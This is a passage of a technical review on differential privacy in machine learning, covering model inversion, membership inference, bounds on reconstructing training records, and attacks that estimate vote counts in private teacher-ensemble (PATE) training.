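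A stricter standard would require a model to reveal nothing about a person beyond what an observer already knew. No useful model can meet it. Suppose an observer knows that a woman is two inches taller than the national average. Publishing the average then reveals her exact height to that observer, whether or not her own measurement was included in it.

Differential privacy makes a weaker promise. As Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) put it in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, an adversary draws the same conclusions whether or not my data is in the database. They illustrate the limits of that promise with a clinical study of smoking and lung disease. An insurer that reads the study may start to charge smokers more, including those who refused to take part.

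The same disagreement has arisen over census data. A 2021 working paper by Kenny and colleagues used the data to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. Predictions from a differentially private version of the data were about as accurate as those from the ordinary version, and the paper concluded that the private version might not protect everyone. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that differential privacy should produce this result. If we know that smoking causes cancer and learn that a Mr S. smokes, we can infer that his risk is higher, but the research that established the link did not violate his privacy. They write, "To conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack." They add that the census prediction changes if the voter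 moves house or changes their name, so it describes how names and places relate to ethnicity rather than the voter.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which links a model's vulnerability to inversion to its predictive power, supports both this view and the previous one. If every accurate model is open to inversion, one can conclude either that private training fails or that inversion measures accuracy, not privacy.

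### Leaving one person out

The argument implies a test for any attack: would it have worked as well if this person's record had been left out? *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) turns the test into a number for attacks that guess a hidden attribute:

advantage = Pr[correct guess | person from the training data] − Pr[correct guess | person from the general population].

For the warfarin attack on VKORC1, this advantage is the gap of about four points between patients in the study and everyone else. Shokri and colleagues add that an attacker could not observe this gap without already knowing who was in the study. The gap is still above zero, though, and because it is an average, it could be much larger for a few unusual patients.

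The privacy budget limits how badly a model can fail this test. The 2018 MNIST student has an ε of 1.97. If an attack on it succeeds 90% of the time when a certain image is in the private data, removing that image can multiply the 10% failure rate by at most e^1.97, or about 7.2. The attack would therefore still succeed at least 28% of the time. This is a weak lower bound, and the real change for a class representative is probably tiny, since each digit has about 6,000 private images.

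Shokri and colleagues also argue that inversion does not recover training data. They say it returns an average of the features that characterise a class, and can neither construct a particular training image nor tell whether a given image was in the training set. To illustrate this, they inverted a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. None of the results showed a recognisable object. The best of them, such as the trucks, vaguely resembled the average of their class.

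They put this down to the variety within each class, but the experiment can't isolate that cause. The same kind of attack returned noise from Zhang and colleagues' networks for recognising celebrities, where every class was one person, so the cause may be the convolutional network. Some attacks don't return an average. Those that search with an image generator produce one convincing example, or a recognisable one on digits, but it still need not match any training image. Resemblance is also poor evidence of a match on MNIST. Shokri and colleagues point out that the images in each class are so alike that any recovered digit resembles every one of them, whether or not it was in the training set.

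In a talk, Shmatikov (2017), one of Shokri's co-authors, applied the point to the class images that Hitaj and colleagues had recovered. He noted how similar they looked to training data, asked whether this meant that privacy was broken, and referred his audience to McSherry's post. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, separate attacks on individual records from attacks on features of the dataset, much as McSherry's argument would, but they class model inversion, along with reconstruction, as an attack on individual records.

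Shokri and colleagues prefer membership inference as a measure of what people risk by contributing their data. If a model concerns a disease, learning that a patient's record helped to train it can reveal that the patient has the disease. But the population argument can also be applied to membership inference. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) points out that the attacks in the literature pick out members from a known population, and that belonging to a random sample is not sensitive in itself. If everyone in that population has lung cancer, learning who was in the sample reveals no diagnosis. So membership reveals the disease only to an attacker who starts from people who may or may not have it.

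### An attacker who doesn't need inversion

In his master's thesis, *Attacking Differentially Private CNNs Trained with PATE*, Ihrig (2021) applies the argument to private aggregation. He tested students with membership and property inference but left out inversion, more for methodological reasons than because of the ethics of inference.

A direct inversion would need one of the teachers, which have been discarded, so the attacker can invert only the student. This would give the attacker either the average features of a class or an example from the distribution behind the training data. But the attacker already has examples, because private aggregation assumes that the public images may be released along with the student. Running those images through the student sorts them into classes. Ihrig concludes that the attacker can get the same result without inversion, and doubts that inversion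 threatens privacy here.

For MNIST, it is hard to dispute that inverting a class breaches nobody's privacy. An attacker who ran the 2016 student's 9,000 public digits back through the model would get roughly 900 real sevens, and so would have no reason to synthesise one by inversion.

Ihrig's argument is weaker as a claim about leakage, because it shows only that the attacker has an easier route than inversion. In the drug example, the attacker could use the student to sort public scans instead of inverting it, and would still learn from the private records what distinguishes a responder. Ihrig's argument does not settle whether this harms anyone, which is the question McSherry's argument addresses.

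### When the private data differs from the public data

Ihrig thinks a class average could be informative in one case, when the private images follow a different distribution from the public ones. He argues that to notice the difference, the attacker would need the true labels of the public images or knowledge of their distribution. With either, the attacker could compare the public images with the student's outputs directly, and again would not need inversion.

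Suppose a postal company trains teachers on mail from a country where nearly everyone puts a bar through their sevens, but its public images come from a country where few people do. Many of the teachers vote "1" on uncrossed sevens, and the student learns to do the same. An attacker who runs the public images through the student finds many uncrossed sevens labelled "1". The attacker can see that these are sevens, and can infer that the private writers usually cross theirs.

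The attack has not revealed any writer's own handwriting, and leaving out any one letter would not change the result. The attacker has still learned something about the group that the owner never meant to publish. This hardly matters for handwriting, but if the private records came from a clinic and the public ones from the general population, the difference between them might be the clinic's speciality or its patients' ethnicity. Ihrig's property inference tests, which a later section examines, suggest that a student model can reveal such facts.

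Some researchers therefore want a separate guarantee for facts about a whole dataset or the population behind it. Ihrig cites a group that calls this attribute privacy. A slide presentation on the site of the US National Academies describes the general form, which compares how likely an output is if a secret is true with how likely it is if the secret is false. Pufferfish, one of the definitions that the slides list, lets the owner choose the secrets. For a secret s, a method M must satisfy

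Pr[M(D) ∈ S | s is true] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S | s is false]

for every set S of possible outputs, and the same inequality with "true" and "false" exchanged. It must hold for every distribution that the owner thinks the private data D might have come from. If s is a fact about Bob's record, this is close to ordinary differential privacy. If s is "most of the writers cross their sevens", it is a much stronger demand. MNIST has about 6,000 sevens. Moving from 40% crossed to 60% crossed would change about 1,200 of them, or nearly five for each of 250 teachers, so every vote could change. A guarantee for one image gives no useful protection against that.

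The definition can protect a fact about a group only if the student can do its task without that fact. An owner could require that a digit classifier not reveal which country its writers came from, provided the classifier doesn't need that information to recognize digits. But if s is the link between a scan and a drug response, training must produce nearly the same student whether or not the link exists, so the student cannot predict the response.

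### When a class is one person

The population argument is weakest for face recognition. Shokri and colleagues accept that an averaged face is recognisable there, because every photograph in a class shows the same person. They say this happens only in face recognition, but speaker recognition and any other system with one class per person would seem to have the same problem.

The left-out test gives different answers here depending on whether a "record" is a photograph or a person. If a woman has seven photographs in the training data, an attacker can recover her face about as well after one is removed, but the model has nothing of her to recover after all seven are removed. Abadi and colleagues rely on the first meaning in their 2017 paper when they explain why private aggregation should be intuitive. They reason that if 100 independently trained models agree that a picture shows a cat,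 the answer probably doesn't depend on any particular picture in the training sets. Ihrig notes that the usual definition tacitly assumes at most one record per person.

The following example is reasoned from the definitions, not taken from an experiment. It has 40 people, 250 teachers and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40. The number of teachers and the noise match the 2018 MNIST mechanism, but this version never refuses to answer a query. The public data must include photographs of the woman, or the teachers would have nothing of hers to label.

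Suppose first that all her private photographs go to one teacher. Only that teacher can recognise her. The other 249 vote for other people, and the noise hides the one vote for her. The student can't learn her name, so an attacker has no class to invert. The guarantee also covers her completely, since removing all her photographs changes at most one vote.

If her photographs are spread over k teachers, more teachers can vote for her, but removing her can change all k votes. *Class 2*, a set of course notes by Team Nematode, gives the usual rule of multiplying ε by k, which works when δ is zero. With Gaussian noise δ isn't zero, and it grows very fast with k, so it is cleaner to work with the votes directly.

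Ihrig's version of the privacy proof treats a vote as two noisy counts, because a teacher that changes its mind takes a vote from one class and gives it to another. A count that can change by Δ costs Δ²/(2σ²) in ρ, the measure that adds up over queries. For one teacher Δ is 1, and the two counts together cost 1/σ². If k teachers change, Δ is k, and the cost of each label becomes

ρ = 2 · k²/(2σ²) = k²/σ².

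Doubling the number of teachers trained on her photographs therefore quadruples ρ. The table converts ρ to ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, assuming that the remaining teachers spread their votes evenly over the other 39 people.

| Teachers with her photographs (k) | Chance that the vote names her correctly | ε for her, after one label | ε for her, after 286 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.17 | 3 |
| 7 | 3% | 1.2 | 29 |
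| 50 | 18% | 10 | 590 |
| 100 | 60% | 23 | 2,070 |
| 150 | 92% | 40 | 4,450 |

Random guessing would name her 2.5% of the time. With seven photographs, as in the AT&T collection, she has already lost most of her protection after 286 labels, though the student has learned almost nothing about her. Once she has enough photographs for the vote to usually name her correctly, the bound is meaningless. Each photograph has the same guarantee in every row, an ε of about 3 after 286 labels.

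Changing the number of teachers or the amount of noise doesn't help. Her votes are distinguishable from the noise only if k is several times σ, which makes k²/σ² well above 1 for every label.

These figures are upper limits, and her real loss could be much smaller, but it can't be small if the student works. Suppose the student identifies her correctly 95% of the time, and would do no better than a 1-in-40 guess without her photographs. Including them makes a correct answer 38 times as likely, so by the definition of differential privacy ε must be at least ln 38, or about 3.6. For a classifier of 1,000 people the same calculation gives 6.9. A face recogniser that recognises her reliably can't also give her strong person-level protection, however the owner trains it.

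An attacker may not need to reconstruct her face, because Ihrig's shortcut works here too. The attacker can run the public photographs through the student and keep those it labels with her name. The photographs were already public, but the link between her face and her name is a fact about one person that came from the private data. If the classes are patients at a clinic, the link also shows that she is a patient there.

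The conflict disappears when the classes aren't people. If the teachers learn to detect a skin condition, the owner can give all of a patient's photographs to one teacher. Each patient then affects at most one vote, so the published ε covers all of that patient's photographs together, and the teachers can still agree about the condition. MNIST could be split the same way, with about 250 writers for 250 teachers, but each teacher would train on only one person's handwriting and would probably vote less accurately on everyone else's.

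## View four: what privacy bounds is the recovery of a single record

An inversion attack on a digit classifier produces an image of some seven, while a different attacker wants to recover the particular seven that one high-school pupil wrote for the NIST collection. Differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, so it directly limits the second attacker. People who hold the fourth view judge a private model by that limit.

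Membership inference is the easier attack, so a model that hides whether a record was in the training data also hides what the record contains. But hiding membership takes a lot of noise. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, point out that private MNIST classifiers need an ε of about 2 to reach reasonable accuracy. At that budget, the guarantee still allows an attacker who starts with even odds to be right about membership 88% of the time. Membership is also often not secret. Everyone may know who uses a social network, but the photographs they share privately are sensitive. The fourth view therefore concerns how much noise it takes to protect the content of a record.

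### An attacker who knows every record but one

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who has every training record except one, the model's weights, and the training algorithm with all its settings. The attacker may also have other data of the same kind. Hardly any real attacker knows this much. The paper uses this setting because a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones, and because the definition of differential privacy already assumes such an attacker.

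Against simple models, the attack takes only algebra. Consider logistic regression, the two-class version of the one-layer digit classifier, with a constant input of 1 added to every image. Training ends where the gradient of the total loss is zero. Each record contributes its inputs x_i multiplied by its error r_i, which is the predicted probability minus the true label. A penalty on large weights contributes λθ, where θ is the list of weights. If x_t is the missing record, then

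r_t · x_t = −( Σ r_i · x_i + λθ ),

where the sum covers all the other records. The attacker can compute everything on the right. The first entry of x_t is the constant 1, so the first entry of the result is the error r_t, and dividing by it leaves the image. For example, if the result begins (0.2, 0.1, 0.18), the error is 0.2 and the first two pixels are 0.5 and 0.9. The recovery is exact, it needs no idea of what the image looks like, and it works whether or not the model overfits.

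On a one-layer student trained by private aggregation, the same algebra would recover only a missing public image.

Deep networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained another network, which they call a reconstructor, to do the job.

1. Add one substitute image to the known records and train a classifier exactly as the owner did.
2. Repeat this with thousands of different substitutes, and save each classifier's weights alongside its substitute.
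3. Train the reconstructor to turn a classifier's weights into the substitute that went into it.
4. Give the reconstructor the weights of the published classifier.

The MNIST classifier had one hidden layer of ten units and learned from 10,000 known images plus the target. The researchers measured the mean squared error per pixel over 1,000 targets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For comparison, they found the closest match to each target among the images the attacker already held.

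| | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already held | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Reconstructor, standard settings | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attacker sees only the classifier's raw scores | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attacker doesn't know the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

With the standard settings, the attack clearly extracted something specific to the target. On MNIST, it needed about 8,000 substitute classifiers before its reconstructions were closer to the target than the closest image the attacker already held. It failed when the attacker didn't know the initial random weights, even when the attacker trained five million classifiers, 500 for each of 10,000 substitutes. An owner who keeps those weights secret may be safe from this attack, but there is no proof that a better one would also fail.

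Balle and colleagues also attacked MNIST classifiers trained with clipped gradients and Gaussian noise. The reconstructor failed even at large values of ε, where the noise barely reduced accuracy. At small values, it returned realistic digits that looked nothing like the targets. A realistic image is therefore not evidence that an attack on a private model has recovered a record.

### How much a private model can improve a guess

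Balle and colleagues call a training method (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no informed attacker can reconstruct the missing record to within an error of η with probability above γ. A probability distribution π over possible records represents what the attacker already knows. Let κ be the probability that the best guess made without seeing the model comes within η of a record drawn from π.

Differential privacy limits how far the model can raise κ, and the proof takes three steps.

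1. Fix the attack. For each possible record z, let S_z be the set of models from which the attack would recover z to within η.
2. Swap z for some fixed record z₀ in the training data. By the definition of differential privacy, the chance that training on z produces a model in S_z is at most e^ε times the chance that training on z₀ does, plus δ.
3. Average over all z drawn from π. The left side becomes the attacker's real chance of success. On the right, the model no longer depends on z, so the attacker is guessing blind and succeeds with probability at most κ.

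Therefore

chance of recovery ≤ e^ε · κ + δ.

Balle and colleagues state the result for δ = 0, and the extra δ follows from the definition of differential privacy. At ε = 2, access to a model can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing correctly by about 7.4, and at ε = 10 by about 22,000. The table uses δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Chance of a correct blind guess | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
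| 1 in 10 | 74% | none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.075% | none |
| 1 in a million | 0.0017% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0010% | 0.0032% |

An ε of 10 is useless against an attacker who only has to guess a four-digit number, which has 10,000 possibilities, but it still protects a record that nobody could have guessed. The last row also shows that, because of δ, this formula never brings the limit below one in 100,000, however unlikely the blind guess.

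The simple formula is loose when there are few candidates. For N equally likely records and δ = 0, an older result that Balle and colleagues cite gives a bound of e^ε/(N − 1 + e^ε). At ε = 2, this is 45% with ten candidates, compared with 74% in the table. With two candidates it is 88%, the same figure Guo and colleagues give for membership inference.

An attacker who knows only the range of an image's pixel values has an extremely small κ, because κ shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions d and images have many pixels. Balle and colleagues prove that in such cases recovery stays almost impossible as long as ε grows more slowly than d. This is the main argument for tolerating a large ε when only the content of records is sensitive.

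They also prove a converse, which shows a limit of the argument. Suppose the attacker has narrowed the target down to two records, one of them e^ε times as likely as the other. If, for every such pair, no model produced by a training method helps the attacker do better than guessing the likelier record, then the method is ε-differentially private. Protecting against every possible attacker, including those who already know almost everything, therefore requires ε-differential privacy.

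### Tighter limits for DP-SGD

The factor e^ε describes the worst output that a private method could produce, and most outputs reveal far less. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) therefore derives its bound from the noise itself. Some set of outputs would lead the attacker to the right answer, and without the target in the data, this set has probability at most κ. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most the highest probability that any set within that limit could reach once the target is included. The paper calls this maximum the blow-up function.

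If every record takes part in every training step, the blow-up function has a simple form. The whole run is then worth no more to the attacker than one reading from a bell curve, whose centre moves by some number of standard deviations, s, when the target is present. The limit is

chance of recovery ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(κ) + s ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. When each step uses only a random sample of the records, Hayes and colleagues estimate the limit by simulation.

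They also built an attack to test how tight the limit was. The attacker has a shortlist of candidate records and sees every noisy gradient from training. At each step the attacker subtracts the gradients of the known records, then measures how well the remainder lines up with the gradient each candidate would have produced. The attacker picks the candidate with the highest total. On CIFAR-10 with ten candidates, the attack came close to the limit at ε of 1, 10 and 100. The earlier limit from Balle and colleagues ruled out nothing at 10 or 100.

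The same ε can allow quite different reconstruction risks. Hayes and colleagues fixed ε at 4 and the number of steps at 100, then varied the share of records used in each step and adjusted the noise to match. With ten candidate records, raising that share from 1% to 99% raised the upper bound on the attack's success rate from about 20% to about 35%, and the actual success rate from about 15% to about 32%. An owner who cares about reconstruction can therefore learn more from the noise and sampling settings than from ε.

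Without a shortlist, the attacker has a much harder task. Hayes and colleagues also searched for an image whose gradients fitted the noisy ones, knowing only the target's size and pixel range. This began to work only at ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Even this attacker had every intermediate gradient, which an owner keeps private by publishing only the finished model.

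### Limits on the error itself

Guo and colleagues bound the size of the attacker's error instead of the chance of success. They treat the missing record as an unknown quantity that the attacker estimates from the model, and apply a classical limit on the precision of such estimates. If each value lies between 0 and 1 and the attacker's guesses average out to the true value, then

mean squared error ≥ 1 / ( 4(e^ε₂ − 1) ).

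Here ε₂ is the privacy loss under Rényi differential privacy of order 2, which equals 2ρ under concentrated differential privacy. If the secret is an age between 0 and 100 and ε₂ is 2, the typical error is at least about 20 years. A membership attacker could do well at that ε₂, but nobody could learn the person's age precisely.

They derived a tighter limit for each record from Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in that record shifts the distribution of models. For a private classifier that told 0s from 1s in MNIST with 99.95% accuracy, the formula above guaranteed only that the attacker's error would be at least about 0.02. The Fisher limit was above 1 for every training image, which is a larger error than the attacker would make by guessing any valid image at random.

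To test these per-image leakage predictions, Guo and colleagues reduced the noise until ε₂ was 2.5 million and ran the algebraic attack 10,000 times on each image. The attack perfectly recovered the images with the highest predicted leakage and failed on those with the lowest. On CIFAR-10, the images with the most leakage were unusual ones that even people found hard to classify. A single ε for the whole dataset does not show how much leakage varies between images.

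Guo and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the attacker's guesses average out to the truth is a serious restriction. A real attacker knows what digits look like and skews its guesses towards them. Some images in Guo and colleagues' own experiment broke the Fisher limit, probably because the attack's guesses were also heavily biased on the records that were hardest to recover.

### A threshold at the data's dimension

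Balle and colleagues had shown that a privacy budget well below the number of dimensions, d, prevents recovery, but nobody had shown that a larger budget permits it. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) shows this for one kind of model and finds the threshold at about ρ = d, where ρ measures privacy loss.

The half of the result that rules out recovery holds for any method with a ρ guarantee and any attack. It combines two facts.

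- The guarantee limits how much information the released model carries about the missing record. On average it is at most ρ nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits.
- A good copy of the record needs a certain amount of information. If the record has d independent, normally distributed entries, pinning it down until the squared error is a fraction D of its original size takes at least (d/2) · ln(1/D) nats.

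Putting them together gives

D ≥ e^(−2ρ/d).

If ρ is a tenth of d, the attacker's squared error is at least 82% of the error from always guessing the average. This lower bound falls to 14% at ρ = d and almost zero at ρ = 5d. For data that aren't normally distributed, the formula uses differential entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible records are, in place of the normal distribution.

The other half is an attack on linear regression. The owner fits the regression with a cap on each record's influence, then adds Gaussian noise once to the finished weights. The attacker applies Balle and colleagues' algebra to the noisy weights. The remainder now points only roughly towards the missing record, so the attacker rescales it to a typical length. The result may be a photographic negative of the record, which a person could easily spot. With enough training data and fairly strong regularisation,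 the relative squared error is at most a constant times d/ρ, so the copy becomes accurate once ρ is much larger than d.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic data and on a classifier that distinguished elephants from pandas in ImageNet photographs. They varied d by shrinking the photographs to several resolutions, the largest being 64 by 64 pixels in three colours (d = 12,288). When they plotted the error against ρ/d, the curves for all resolutions overlapped, and the attack went from failing to succeeding near ρ/d = 1.

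The number of pixels overstates how much real images vary, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar. The researchers therefore extended both halves to data in a flat s-dimensional subspace, and the threshold moved from d to s. In an experiment on frogs and trucks from CIFAR-10, the attacker kept only the s directions in which the known images varied most, and the error again depended on ρ/s. With s = 10, the attack eventually stopped improving as ρ grew, because ten directions can't hold all the detail of a photograph.

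The threshold fits the earlier results on MNIST reasonably well. By the usual conversion,

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)),

the ε of 100 to 1,000 at which Hayes and colleagues' search began to work corresponds to a ρ of roughly 50 to 800. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and its effective dimension is smaller. The match is only rough, since their attack was on DP-SGD and the successful half of the 2026 theorem covers linear regression with noise added at the end.

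### From membership to whole records

Levi and Dagan (2026) show in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* that, in their setting, an attacker with a good enough membership test can recover whole records. In that setting, an owner can't use the results above to justify a large ε by arguing that an attacker may learn who was in the data but not what their records contain.

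The attacker chooses the data distribution. For a training set of n records and a small error probability β, the attacker draws n²/β candidate records, and the training data is a random sample from this list. After training, the attacker runs the membership test on every candidate and keeps those that pass. The list is long enough that the same record is unlikely to appear twice in the training data, and short enough to search.

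The test needs a false alarm rate on the order of β²/n², so that it probably produces none across the whole list. If it also detects a fraction q of the real training records, where q is much larger than β, the attacker ends up with about q·n genuine records and, with high probability, no wrong ones.

Levi and Dagan then apply this to stochastic convex optimisation, a broad class of learning problems in which the loss is bowl-shaped. They prove that if a learner is accurate on every distribution while using close to the minimum amount of data, then for some distribution an attacker can efficiently recover a constant fraction of the learner's training records.

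The theorem relies on a specially designed data distribution, so it does not show that reconstruction works on MNIST, where nobody can design the distribution of handwriting. It also doesn't contradict the threshold at the data's dimension, because the attacker has a finite list of n²/β records. For 60,000 images and β = 1%, the list would have 360 billion entries. Identifying one of them takes about 27 nats, far fewer than a threshold of 784 would suggest. An owner who sets ρ by counting pixels assumes that no attacker could ever have such a list.

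The theorem's premise fails when ε is small. With the same figures, the test could raise a false alarm only about once in 36 trillion tries. Differential privacy caps its detection rate at e^ε times that false-alarm rate, plus δ. At ε near 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the cap is about one in 100,000, but the theorem needs a detection rate much higher than 1%.

### The budget of an MNIST student

The same calculations apply to a privately aggregated student. In the 2018 run on MNIST, Papernot and colleagues submitted 640 images to 250 teachers, which answered 286 of them. As in the earlier calculation, each answer adds 1/σ₂² = 1/1,600 to ρ. The agreement check adds less, because it uses only the highest count, which changes by at most 1, and its noise is larger (σ₁ = 150). Each check adds 1/(2σ₁²) = 1/45,000, whether or not the teachers go on to answer.

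| Step | Number | ρ each | Total ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 286 | 1/1,600 | 0.179 |
| Agreement checks | 640 | 1/45,000 | 0.014 |
| Both | | | 0.193 |

The argument of Cairney-Leeming and colleagues implies that the student contains, on average, at most 0.193 nats (0.28 bits) of information about any one private image. Identifying one image among 60,000 takes about 16 bits.

A total ρ of 0.193 is about 4,000 times smaller than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which similar images differ, are mostly around a dozen, which is still about 60 times larger than ρ. If digits were normally distributed in 12 dimensions, the attacker's squared error would be at least 97% of the error from guessing the average. The 97% is an illustration, because real digits lie on a curved surface, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues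 leave curved surfaces to future work.

The limit from Hayes and colleagues doesn't depend on dimension, and it also applies to the votes because they too use Gaussian noise. Together, the answers and checks are equivalent to one draw from a Gaussian whose mean shifts by √(2ρ), or 0.62, standard deviations when one record changes.

| Equally likely candidates | Chance of a correct blind guess | Limit with the student |
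|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 73% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 60,000 | 0.0017% | 0.021% |

These limits hold for an informed attacker who also has all 286 noisy labels, and an attacker with only the student can do no better. The formula from Guo and colleagues gives a minimum error of 0.53 per pixel, but it applies only to unbiased guesses. Always guessing a blank image would give an error of about 0.11, since most of an MNIST image is background, so the formula is almost meaningless on MNIST.

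### Which ε to trust

The published ε of 1.97 depends on the teachers' agreement, so it applies to the owner's particular dataset. But a limit on reconstruction has to hold for every possible value of the missing record.

| Way of counting | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| Published, using the teachers' agreement | 1.97 | 7 |
| The same, made safe to publish | about 2.5 | 12 |
| Worst case for 286 answers and 640 checks | 3.17 | 24 |
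| Worst case if the teachers had answered all 640 | 4.78 | 119 |

To publish the data-dependent figure safely, Papernot and colleagues add random noise to it, with a standard deviation of 0.385, on top of a fixed 2.52. They describe such results as somewhat optimistic, because they chose some of the settings after looking at the data. The worst-case rows need no noise, but the owner learned the number of answers, 286, only from the run. To promise a figure in advance, the owner would have to cap the number of answers or assume that the teachers answer every query, which gives ρ = 0.41. Even then, recovering a whole digit would be infeasible.

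### What the limits leave open

All of these limits depend on correct privacy accounting. Ge and colleagues trained their student on synthetic images from a generator that had used the private data without noise, so the student's true ρ could be far above the figure for its votes. The 2018 settings have a smaller gap of the same kind, because Papernot and colleagues found the threshold and noise levels by trying many combinations, and the total of 0.193 leaves out whatever that search might reveal.

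The limits also depend on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker has narrowed the record to two candidates, the MNIST student could still raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 73%. If the private data contains near-copies of the target, an informed attacker already has them and hardly needs the student.

Because ρ grows with the square of the number of teachers that hold a person's records, a writer whose digits are spread over 100 teachers has a ρ of about 1,900. At that value, the threshold theorem no longer rules out recovering one digit's worth of detail about their handwriting.

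The limits also don't rule out recovering class images. Suppose we set the allowed error η so loosely that any ordinary image of a seven counts as a recovery of the target. A blind guess of a typical seven then succeeds about one time in ten, or nearly always if the attacker knows the target's label, and the formula allows these success rates. In the drug example, the student can fully learn what distinguishes responders while its ρ for each patient stays below 0.2.

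## What passes through the noisy votes

The private records affect a student almost entirely through the labels that win the noisy votes, and the 2018 MNIST student received only 286 of these labels. The previous section gave an upper bound on what the labels can reveal about one record. A real attacker may learn much less than this bound allows, but the labels can reveal a fact that many records share even if they stay far below the bound for each record.

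The most striking attacks need access to the live teachers. A customer of a prediction service may be able to send them queries for months, but someone who downloads a student has no access to them.

### Counting the votes by repeating a query

If an attacker sends the same image twice, the teachers cast the same votes both times and only the noise changes. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) uses this to estimate how many votes each label received, which the owner never publishes.

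Suppose there are only two labels, and 150 of 250 teachers vote "yes" while 100 vote "no". The noise on each count has a standard deviation of 40.

1. The attacker sends the same input many times and records how often "yes" comes back.
2. Each count gets its own noise, so the noise on the difference between them has a standard deviation of 40√2, or about 57. "Yes" therefore wins with probability Φ(50/57), which is about 81%.
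3. The attacker knows the noise level, because the owner publishes it, and runs the formula backwards. If "yes" wins 81% of the time, its lead must be about 50 votes.
4. If the attacker also knows that there are 250 teachers, a lead of 50 means 150 votes against 100.

After 1,000 answers, the estimate of 150 would typically be off by a little over one vote, and after 100 answers by about four.

With ten digits, the chance that digit k wins is

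Pr[k wins] = ∫ φ_k(a) · Π_{i≠k} Φ_i(a) da,

where φ_k is the probability density of digit k's noisy count and Φ_i(a) is the chance that digit i's noisy count falls below a. Nobody can invert this by hand, so the attacker starts with ten counts of zero and adjusts them by gradient descent until the formula matches the observed frequencies. Adding the same number to all ten counts changes nothing in the formula, so the last step shifts them until they add up to the number of teachers.

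Wang and colleagues simulated the attack on vote counts that Papernot and colleagues had released, 15 from MNIST and 15 from SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. The attacker spent the whole privacy budget of the 2018 student for that dataset on a single image. The attack put 11% of the votes under the wrong digit on MNIST, at ε = 1.97, and 5% on SVHN, at ε = 4.96.

The MNIST figure is less impressive than it looks. An attacker could query once, guess 190 votes (about the middle of the released collection) for the winning digit and split the other 60 equally among the remaining digits. On the 15 MNIST vote counts the researchers list, this guess misplaces about 13% of the votes. It is far off only for images on which the teachers were divided.

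The attack is much more accurate with more queries. With 10,000 queries on one image, it often misplaced as few as 3% of the votes, at an ε of roughly 1 to 12. Wang and colleagues call 10,000 queries a moderate number for a client training a student, but it is 35 times as many labels as the 2018 MNIST student received.

### Why more noise can help

For a fixed number of queries, the attack became more accurate as the researchers raised the noise from 40 to 100. They write that "differential privacy makes our attack possible." Without noise, every query returns the label with the most votes, so the attacker learns nothing about the other labels. With noise, other labels occasionally win, and the attacker estimates their counts from how often that happens.

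The table shows this for two labels that receive 230 and 20 votes, after 1,000 answers. The last column uses worst-case accounting at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Times the losing label wins | What the attacker can conclude about the winner's 230 votes | ε for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | At least about 145 | 31 |
| 40 | Usually 0 | At least about 200 | 6.0 |
| 100 | About 69 | 230, give or take 4 | 2.2 |
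| 400 | About 355 | 230, give or take 12 | 0.5 |

ε falls steadily down the table, while the attacker does best at a noise of 100. There is no contradiction, because ε limits what the answers reveal about one record, and one record can change at most one vote. To tell 150 votes from 149 in the two-label example, an attacker would need something like 6,700 answers, at a worst-case ε of about 18. A rough count of all the votes is far cheaper, and the guarantee was never meant to hide it.

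*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, 2024), a master's thesis that extends the paper, suggests that the vote counts could support membership inference, because more teachers should label a record correctly if it was in the training data. The same difficulty applies here, since each record trains only one teacher and the attacker would be looking for a difference of one vote in 250. The thesis does not test the idea.

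The owner could store each answer and return it whenever the same query comes back. An attacker could get around this by changing a few pixels each time, and if the owner then grouped similar queries together, attackers would disguise them better. Wang discusses these tactics but does not test them. Storing answers would also be impossible in versions of private aggregation that keep the queries secret from the owner. A firm limit on total ε is simpler. Under worst-case accounting, an ε of 1.97 allows about 124 answers with noise of 40, though accounting that considers how strongly the teachers agree allows more.

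The thesis abstract also says that the attacks become much stronger when the attacker controls some of the teachers, but the thesis reports no experiment on this. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, repeats the claim in nearly the same words and adds no evidence. The claim is still plausible. If an attacker controlled 50 of the 230 teachers voting for the winner above and switched their votes to the losing label, the lead would shrink from 210 to 110. With noise of 40, the losing label would then win about 2.6% of the time instead of once in 10,000, which is often enough for the attacker to count.

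### Guessing a doctorate from a disagreement

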